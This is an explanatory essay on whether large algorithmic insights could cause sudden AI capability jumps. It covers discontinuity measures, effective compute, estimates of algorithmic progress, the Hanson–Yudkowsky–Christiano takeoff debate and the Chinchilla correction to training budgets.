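# Why lumpy algorithmic innovation might not produce sudden AI capability jumps

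## What a capability jump is, and how a large insight is supposed to cause one

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from larger computers and partly from better methods. Most new methods improve AI systems a little, but a few, such as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, change what the whole field can build. Many people infer from this unevenness that one research group with a large enough idea could suddenly turn a mediocre system into a formidable one, perhaps within a month. Developers and governments would then have little chance to learn from weaker systems first, which is why writers on AI risk have argued about such a jump since at least 2008. But the inference has several steps, and the size of the idea establishes only one of them.

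### Compute, algorithms and scaling

Developers build a modern AI system by training it. A program runs through large amounts of data, compares the system's outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The algorithms include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting the numbers, and the order and form in which the data arrive. Scaling means using much the same algorithms with more compute, usually on a larger network and more data. It has worked reliably enough that developers can often predict roughly how much better a larger system will be.

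An algorithmic advance lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute. Each training recipe has a rising line, and a better recipe shifts the line to the left. One such shift came when the field replaced LSTMs, an older design for handling sequences such as text, with Transformers. The essay uses the term "software progress" because much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data rather than cleverer procedures, so "algorithm" in this debate has to cover data as well.

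Suppose a developer can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and a new method gives a result for which the old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵. The factor of four is the compute-equivalent gain, the amount by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new method's result. (Epoch AI calls it the "compute efficiency gain".) Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain:

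effective compute = 10²⁵ × 4 = 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the developer also doubles its hardware, effective compute rises to 8 × 10²⁵. The developer could instead use the gain to reproduce last year's system with a quarter of the computing. This arithmetic assumes that the method helps by the same factor in small and large runs, which is not always true.

Suppose the field produces ten advances in a year, nine of them worth a factor of 1.1 each and the tenth worth a factor of 4. The nine small ones multiply to about 2.4, and all ten to about 9.4. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into added lengths, the one big advance accounts for about 62 per cent of the year's improvement. Innovation like this, in which a few advances contribute much more than the rest, is called lumpy. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who used it in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*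 (2018) for progress that arrives in fewer and larger packages than is usual in other fields. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* notes that nobody has fixed how uneven the packages must be. Almost any field of research is lumpy by a loose enough standard.

A year whose progress comes mostly from one large advance need not produce a jump. If the field finds one fourfold advance in most years, the trend line already includes them, and the next one leaves progress about where an observer would have expected. To stand out, an advance has to exceed the trend, which earlier large advances helped set.

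### Measuring a jump

The standard way to measure the size of a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AI Impacts is a research project that studies the future of AI, partly by looking at the history of technology. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation of past progress would give. Its size is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose the rating of the best chess program has been rising by 50 points a year, and a new program arrives 250 points above the trend for that date. The jump is then five years. AI Impacts found a real discontinuity of similar size, a little over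 five years, in computer chess ratings in 2007.

The unit allows comparisons between unlike things, such as chess ratings, the speed of ships and the accuracy of an image classifier. A large absolute improvement is a small jump in a field that was already improving quickly, and AI Impacts regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare in any technology. The person measuring still has to choose how to draw the trend. A straight line and an exponential curve through the same points can give very different expectations, and AI Impacts says it uses judgment here.

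The other choice is what to measure. The number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but doesn't matter to anyone. AI Impacts excludes such first appearances and looks at measures that existed, and that people cared about, before the advance. But a measure can also hide a jump that matters. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it; in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A graph of its IQ would show no jump, but a graph of the consequences, which people living through it would be watching, would show a very large one.

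"Capability jump" can mean at least three things. The first is a jump in the capability of the best AI system anywhere, released or not. The second is a jump in how far one developer's best system is ahead of its nearest rival's. The third is a jump in the AI that the world uses, measured by the work it does in companies, laboratories and armies.

The best system's capability, a developer's lead and the capability in use don't always jump together. If a research group publishes a powerful new method on the day it finds it, every well-equipped developer may benefit at once, so that the best system improves sharply while nobody's lead changes. If a developer keeps a strong system private for a year and then releases it to everyone, use jumps on a day when the best system has not improved at all. AI Impacts connects large discontinuities with two worries in particular: that one party gains a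 decisive advantage over all others, and that a single deployment event matters more than everything before it. The first worry depends on a developer's lead, and the second depends on use.

Copying a trained AI system makes an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could create a jump in use where the previous system was nearly as good. Once a developer has trained one system, it can run thousands of copies with little extra effort, so the first very capable system could become a very large workforce within days. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which its maker can also copy onto millions of machines at almost no cost. On each machine, though, it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

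### Sudden and fast are different things

Progress can be very fast without any jump. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of AI development, predicts that about three years will pass between AI systems that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and systems that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within a further year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's essay on the model, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. At no point in the model does a single advance push capability above its previous course.

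Much the same is true of the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Each round of improvement is a little faster than the last, so there is strictly no discontinuity, although AI Impacts accepts that a fast enough loop would look much like one to people outside it. The usual terms obscure this, because writers call the transition from modest to overwhelmingly powerful AI a "takeoff" and call a takeoff without jumps "slow" even when it takes only a few years. Evidence against sudden jumps is therefore not evidence that people will have much time to react.

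In the sudden case that *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* sketches, a single key insight turns AI systems from mere pattern matchers into something truly intelligent, and their abilities go from far below human level to human level or beyond without passing through the levels in between.

### From insight to jump in five premises

That scenario is easy to picture, and the ease conceals how much has to go right. Spelled out, the argument from a large insight to a sudden jump needs these premises:

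1. The gain is large against the trend. The new method adds at one stroke what the field would otherwise have taken years to add.
2. The first working version already delivers most of the gain, and later refinement adds comparatively little.
3. The hardware that the method needs already exists, and the developer can put it to work at once.
4. The method needs little testing at large scale before the developer commits it to a training run at the frontier, meaning one at or near the largest size anyone has attempted.
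5. Rivals do not catch up quickly.

A jump in the best system needs the first four conditions, and a jump in one developer's lead needs all five. For a new insight to cause a jump in what the world uses, the first four must hold and the method, or the products built on it, must spread quickly to many users, which is close to the opposite of the fifth condition.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how steep the trend already is. The Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a best guess that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. A fourfold gain equals about two years of progress at the low end of that range but is unremarkable at the high end.

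If the second, third or fourth premise fails, the improvement still arrives, but gradually. If the first version of the insight behind the fourfold gain yields only a factor of 1.5, and two years of refinement supply the rest, the remaining factor of about 2.7 works out to some 4 per cent a month. The insight is as large as before, and historians may well date the whole gain to the original paper, but anyone tracking the best system month by month would see a modest jump followed by gradual improvement. A wait for new chips, or a year of trials at increasing size, would spread the gain in a similar way.

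The premises are also not independent. An idea simple enough to work at the first attempt probably needs less testing, so the second and fourth premises are likely to hold or fail together. The same simplicity makes the fifth less likely to hold, because a short idea that runs on ordinary hardware is easy to copy once others learn of it. The kind of insight most likely to produce a jump in the best system is therefore unlikely to give its discoverers a lasting lead, unless they can keep it secret.

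A large gain in capability does not require a large idea. The entry on *Lumpiness* describes a technology that needs many small insights, most of which seem to achieve nothing until the last one makes the whole mechanism work. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear reactor dies away if each splitting atom sets off an average of 0.999 further splittings, but grows if the average is 1.001. The first premise is about the size of the effect on capability, so a small final adjustment can satisfy it. Even conclusive evidence that AI research consists mostly of small advances would therefore not rule out a jump by itself.

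### Where the dispute began

The argument took its present form in 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated it on a blog. According to Alexander, Hanson expected AI to transform the world the way industry had, through many inventions over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

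Ten years later Hanson put his reason in terms of lumpiness. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value lies in many small improvements, and he saw no sign that AI was different. He expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers, but he doubted that one team would find a lump big enough to leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, a DeepMind program that used none of what people knew about Go and soon played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. This is a fair defense of his view of the average advance, but Yudkowsky was concerned with the rare extreme.

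In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2018) argues for the gradual view on different grounds. A slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already change the world. As a test of this view, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

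Yudkowsky and Christiano (September 2021) debated that essay almost section by section. Yudkowsky's central objection was that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. He asked where one could find a cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions, and he relied heavily on the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are very similar. He also used the third premise, supposing that the builders of a first working mind could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors. Christiano answered that the decisive question is whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal, and that they seem to build it somewhat before. He added that sharp gains are easier to find where few people have spent money, and that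 the industry will have spent trillions by the time AI is powerful.

Part of the difficulty was that Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about different jumps. Hanson was discussing one team's lead. Christiano's test concerns world output, which AI affects only when people use it. Yudkowsky thought output was a poor guide because regulation and institutional inertia would keep useful AI out of the economy. He expected growth to stay on trend until a system in some laboratory ended the world. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts cannot both be right about output, but a sharp jump inside a laboratory is compatible with Hanson's evidence on the usual size of innovations and with smooth economic growth until then.

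The dispute continued in 2025, when Steven Byrnes defended the sudden view in *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*. He granted that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made many years earlier. One exception he gave was the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. That example shows that people can overlook a simple improvement for a long time, but not that they would do so when an industry is spending trillions on the technology.

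## Converting an efficiency gain into months of progress

Whether an advance is large against the trend is a question about time, but researchers usually report an efficiency gain as a multiple of compute. A short formula connects the two. Suppose a field's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, which makes it gᵗ times larger after t years. A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of m delivers at once what the trend would have delivered in the time t for which gᵗ = m. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives:

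months of progress = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

Gains multiply while the months add up, so a hundredfold gain is worth exactly twice as much time as a tenfold one.

### Two growth rates for two questions

Suppose that each year developers use five times as much training compute and better algorithms triple what each operation achieves. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same figure for recent overall progress. For algorithms alone, the annual growth factor g would be 3.

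| Gain (m) | Months at g = 15 | Months at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 | 8 |
| 10× | 10 | 25 |
| 100× | 20 | 50 |

With g = 15, the result is how much longer the field would have taken to build an equally capable system with its usual growth in hardware and improvement in methods. AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires this figure. With g = 3, the result is how long researchers would have needed to find the same gain through better methods alone. This is a sensible measure of how much an idea mattered to research, and it also applies if hardware has stopped growing. The two results are easy to confuse. For example, a tenfold efficiency gain can equal two years of algorithmic research but put the best system only ten months ahead of schedule.

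AI Impacts considers jumps of more than ten years rare. A ten-year jump needs an efficiency gain of g¹⁰, which is about 577 billion-fold at g = 15. Even if hardware stopped improving and g were 3, it would need a gain of about 59,000-fold.

### How fast algorithms have improved

These results depend on g, which nobody knows well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the algorithmic part from 231 models that appeared between 2012 and 2023, all with known size, amount of training data and publication date. The researchers gathered results from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. Each model had a score for how well it predicted the next word in one of three standard collections of text.

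Their starting point was a known regularity. A model's prediction error falls as its number of adjustable parameters (N) and its quantity of training data (D) increase:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date. If a later model predicts text better than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to algorithms. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

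The paper also converts the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which it estimates at 7.2 (with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7), into nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The formula gives a similar result, 24 months at a halving time of 8.4 months. At g = 15, though, the same gain equals only about nine months. Extrapolating their trend, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that algorithms produced a total gain of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Even if a single insight had delivered all of that in one day, the jump would have been less than four years at g = 15.

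They are cautious about that total because they did not directly observe a gain of that size in their data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and it cannot separate better algorithms from better data. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected. A later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

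Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed this relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k for how much extra compute raises capability. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ in compute. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

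The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, largely because k was estimated from twelve models. When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so a given improvement is equivalent to a large increase in compute. An improvement of 0.3 points is equivalent to 4.5 times as much compute if k is 0.2, but 12 times as much if k is 0.12. The oldest two Llama generations gave values near 0.2 and the third gave 0.12, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

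The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper fits a line through the successive models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 in a weighted average. As a check, the paper compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The newer one beat the older with about a tenth of the compute and came out 7.5 months later, which is close to the reduction expected at 60× a year.

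But this is the catch-up rate, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Followers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* says explicitly that progress at the frontier may differ. The individual lines in its main analysis also give yearly factors from about 2 to about 30,000, and a critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The paper's overall estimate was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Even a precise catch-up rate would be the wrong g for predicting how far a new idea would push the best system above its trend.

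*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) is at the other extreme. Setting aside the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide a training budget, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have yielded less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts better data and hardware-specific tuning separately. As a sanity check he uses nanochat, a small program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at a training cost of $73, against about $43,000 for the original. His rough guess is that this 600-fold saving over seven years combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from data. Without the hardware, the saving is a factor of 100, or about 1.9 a year. Byrnes stresses that he is no expert on training language models, but his figures show how much the estimate depends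 on what counts as an algorithm. Part of the progress that others measure may also come from older methods that help more as computing power grows.

The best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter is the personal view of Anson Ho, first author on both statistical estimates above. His guess includes gains from data and from the training that follows pre-training. The table below adds a 2025 estimate of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, and shows how many months of progress a tenfold gain represents at each pace.

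| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | 10× gain, hardware fixed | 10× gain, hardware growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes (core algorithms only) | 1.3× | 105 months | 15 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 28 months | 11 months |
| Amodei | 4× | 20 months | 9 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 15 months | 8 months |
| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | 12 months | 7 months |

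Depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold efficiency gain equals anything from one to nearly nine years of research, but once hardware growth is included, the size of the jump varies only by a factor of about two. Hardware growth limits the jump because, even if algorithms had not been improving at all, compute growing fivefold a year would match a tenfold gain in 17 months. If the first premise requires a tenfold advance to equal several years of progress, it therefore fails by a wide margin, whichever estimate is right. This conclusion is weaker if developers run out of money or chips. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms improved threefold, the same advance would equal 15 months of progress instead of 10, and with no hardware growth it would equal 25.

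### The sizes of real advances

In an essay on export controls, Amodei calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier". He reports that every leading AI company finds small ones (about 1.2×) frequently, medium ones (about 2×) sometimes, and very large ones (about 10×) "every once in a while". At g = 15, a small multiplier is worth about three and a half weeks of progress, a medium one three months, and a very large one ten months. At his own estimate of fourfold algorithmic progress a year, they are worth about seven weeks, six months, and twenty months.

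Anthropic has far better data on this than outsiders do, but Amodei gives only round numbers and no list of examples. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Henry Josephson and his group at the University of Chicago ran a small experiment on three widely used refinements to the Transformer: a way to keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range, a way to represent word order, and a faster way to run the central calculation on a chip. Together, the three raised efficiency by a factor of about 3.5, which equals between five and six months of progress at g = 15. None of them alone would have been visible on a graph of the best system's capability.

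When algorithms improve faster, a given idea is worth fewer months of progress, because the field needs less time to match it by other means. In a longer passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei mentions a 2020 paper from his team that put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year. At that pace, a tenfold multiplier equals four and a half years of algorithmic research, compared with twenty months at the pace he estimated in 2025.

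Byrnes doubts the fourfold figure. Over seven years it would compound to a gain of about 16,000, which he finds absurd for systems that have used the Transformer throughout, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 per cent of the time. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and useful work falls to 40 per cent until engineers restore it to 60. The engineers have made a 1.5-fold gain, but the company now has only the computing power that the extra chips should have provided in the first place. Anyone who counts both the new chips and the engineers' 1.5 will overstate g, and so understate how many months a real advance is worth. The effect of this error is limited because the formula uses the logarithm of g. Cutting g from 15 to 10 raises the value of a tenfold gain only from ten months to twelve.

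### Past lumps are already in the trend

Suppose, using Amodei's multipliers, that a developer finds two tenfold advances, three twofold ones and nine of 1.2× in six years. Together they multiply efficiency by 100 × 8 × 5.2, or about 4,100, which is almost exactly fourfold a year. The two tenfold advances account for more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Someone who fits a fourfold annual trend to these six years has therefore already assumed that a tenfold advance will arrive every three years.

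Over the next three years, the small and medium multipliers alone improve the developer's algorithms by a factor of about 1.86 a year, or 6.4 in total, compared with 64 on the trend. Then a tenfold advance arrives on schedule and brings the total to 64, which only makes up the ground lost since the previous large advance. A line through the middle of this pattern is about a factor of three above the developer's level just before each large advance and about a factor of three below it just after. If hardware is also growing fivefold a year, that gap is less than five months of progress in either direction.

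A second tenfold advance in the same three years would put the developer nine months above the trend, counting both hardware and algorithms. A single tenfold advance could also stand out if nobody had found one for nine years, because a trend fitted to those years would include only the smaller gains. The advance would then put the developer about a year above that trend. So a single tenfold gain counts as a jump only if such gains have become rarer, and even then the jump is modest as long as hardware keeps growing.

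Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, are a recent example and one of the largest innovations in a decade. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o, an ordinary model, would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on science and mathematics tests, with a range from 1 to 100 times across models and tests. At g = 15, the central estimate comes to ten months of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues projected the earlier trend in the best models' capability, which was already steep, forward from September 2024 and found that this forecast would have been slightly too low for the following year.

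### Advances that have no equivalent in compute

Sometimes there is no sensible value of m to put in the formula. Epoch AI notes that when a compute-equivalent gain is very large, the equivalent training run may be "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text in the world to train a conventional model of that size. If a method lets a system do something that no amount of the old training would have taught it, the gain is infinite, and so is the number of months the formula gives.

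The gain can also vary by task. Reasoning training helped enormously with competition mathematics but hardly at all with guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The same innovation was therefore a jump of a year or more on some tasks and no jump on others, a difference that is lost when results are averaged over many tests.

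A change of paradigm causes a deeper problem, because it can change how much capability each increase in compute adds. In a new kind of AI, each doubling of compute might improve capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. By the old measure, each doubling would count as 31 months of progress at g = 15, and a developer whose compute grew fivefold a year would double it about every five months. After ten doublings, old-style effective compute would have risen by a factor of 10³⁰. A researcher who measured efficiency within the new paradigm might meanwhile find only slow algorithmic progress, since each new model would need almost as much compute as the last to reach a given level. Both measurements would be correct. In such a case, it is safest to compare capability directly with its past trend and leave compute out.

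People who expect a sudden jump usually have a change like this in mind, so the modest size of past multipliers is only weak evidence against their view. It does make their claim more specific, because the jump would require an insight different in kind from those behind the tenfold multipliers that leading companies already find from time to time.

### What a tenfold gain buys in ability

The last step, from effective compute to what AI systems can do, is the least certain. For AI systems that already match the best human researchers, Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms would let a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. The same increase would also raise ability by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human differences within a profession. A gain of that size would take a median professional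 to about the 88th percentile. Near the top of a profession of two million people, rising from three to four standard deviations above the median means going from about 2,700th place to 63rd.

The essay acknowledges that its evidence is thin. It compares the exam results of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ by perhaps 10 to 30 times in effective compute. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test, but only 0.5 higher on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a college entrance exam. Successive OpenAI reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation each in competitive programming and mathematics, and one of those steps used about ten times as much compute. The link between brain size and intelligence in humans suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training record of the Go program AlphaGo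 Zero suggests 2 to 4. Exams and board games are also easier to score than most work, and returns could fall sharply once systems are well beyond the human range.

The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues provides a separate check that stays within the range of existing models. A tenfold gain raises capability by k × ln(10), which is 0.39 points at their average k. That is about two-thirds of the 0.56-point lead of OpenAI's GPT-5 over its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's score predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By that relation, 0.39 points corresponds to tasks about four times as long. The best models had been gaining 0.55 points a year, so the trend would cover 0.39 points in a little over eight months. Using each Llama generation's own k gives six to ten months, a far narrower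 range than the factor of 1 to 50 in their estimate of algorithmic progress.

GPT-4.5 shows how hard it is to judge a tenfold increase in effective compute by impression. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes it as perhaps the only model of its time with solidly ten times the effective compute of its predecessors, and notes that the returns looked somewhat disappointing. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a tenfold increase should add 0.39 points. GPT-4.5 is 0.49 points above the original GPT-4 and 0.32 above GPT-4o, so the step was about the expected size, but smaller reasoning models had by then gained more on the same tests with much less compute.

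A ten-month jump can still be a large change in ability. If Redwood Research's estimate is right, a developer that found such a gain just as its systems matched the best human researchers would get a workforce with nearly four times the output and noticeably more talent, ten months earlier than expected.

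## One-time gains, faster growth, and the 2022 correction to training budgets

A tenfold efficiency gain is a level shift. It puts a developer about ten months ahead of the old trend, and if nothing else changes, the developer will still be ten months ahead five years later. An advance that speeds up progress itself, called a growth-rate change, may add almost nothing in its first month, but its effect keeps growing.

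On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line. If effective compute starts at E₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years:

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ E₀ + t × log₁₀ g

A level shift of size m raises the line by log₁₀ m from the date of the advance without changing its slope. A growth-rate change increases g, so the line gets steeper but doesn't jump. The table compares a tenfold level shift with a doubling of the annual growth factor from 15 to 30, starting from 10²⁵ operations. The entries are powers of ten, with the lead over the old trend in brackets.

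| | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| Tenfold level shift | 27.2 (10 months ahead) | 31.9 (10 months ahead) |
| Growth of 30× a year | 26.5 (3 months ahead) | 32.4 (15 months ahead) |

The faster growth overtakes the level shift after 3.3 years. Only the level shift can be a capability jump, because faster growth raises the line gradually. A method that saves compute normally produces a level shift. Growth stays faster only if something keeps making research more productive, such as AI systems that take over part of the work.

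A one-time gain and a lasting rise in growth can be hard to tell apart at first, because developers rarely adopt a large gain all at once. Suppose a tenfold gain takes two years to work its way into the best systems. It adds a factor of about 3.2 in each of those years, so effective compute grows by 47 times a year instead of 15. For those two years, growth looks the same as if it had permanently risen to 47 times a year. A year later, the two paths are about five months of progress apart at the original rate. Five years after the start, the one-time gain still adds a factor of 10, while permanently faster growth would have added a factor of 316. Only the growth rate after the gain has been fully adopted distinguishes the two, so any claim of lasting faster growth is a guess while developers are still adopting a new method.

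### Dividing a training budget

The 2022 correction to how developers divide their training compute is a good test, because researchers have measured it unusually well. The compute in a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is again the number of parameters and D the quantity of training data, counted in tokens, or word fragments. A fixed budget can therefore pay for a large model that trains on little text or a small model that trains on a lot. If the model is too large, it stops training long before it has learned what it could. If it is too small, extra text does little for it. Somewhere between lies the size with the lowest prediction error.

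*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the first influential rule for choosing the best model size for a given training budget. The researchers, mostly at OpenAI, trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the best size grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the computation used in training, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the budget should make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

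Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind with more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways:

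- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and then found which run had the lowest error at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and varied the size of the model within each. The error traced a valley, and they took the size at the bottom.
- They fitted an equation for the error to all the runs at once: error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text.

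The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when the budget grows tenfold. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

By these estimates, the best model for Gopher's budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ operations had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built one at the upper end of that range and called it Chinchilla.

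| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on the reading tests used to evaluate both.

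The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used an improved version of Gopher's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a model with over four times as much training text is more likely to have seen some of the test material, so they put less weight on pure text prediction than on tests like MMLU. They had only these two comparable runs at full scale. Still, the improvement was so large and broad that the minor changes are unlikely to explain most of it.

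### Where the 2020 rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and much of the final improvement comes as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. To estimate how a model would do with less text, they measured its error partway through training, when the learning rate was still high. A model with a schedule of the right length would have done better at that point, so the method underestimated how well short runs could do. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many under 100 million parameters. The relationship between budget and the best model size is slightly curved, so a trend fitted to small models may not hold for large ones.

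Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, think most of the error arose because Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of their count. These parameters form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and in a small model the table can hold most of the model's parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has about 5.7 million in total, while a model with 1 billion others has 1.05 billion in total. Between the two, the partial count grows a thousandfold but the full count grows only about 180-fold. Using the partial count at small scale therefore makes the best model size appear to rise much faster with the training budget than it does.

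To test this, Pearce and Song started from the 2022 equation, simulated 20 models in the 2020 size range, and counted parameters the 2020 way. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they counted the 2020 way. Switching from the 2020 learning-rate schedule to the 2022 one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies it should fall. These models are tiny, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of the schedule at larger sizes.

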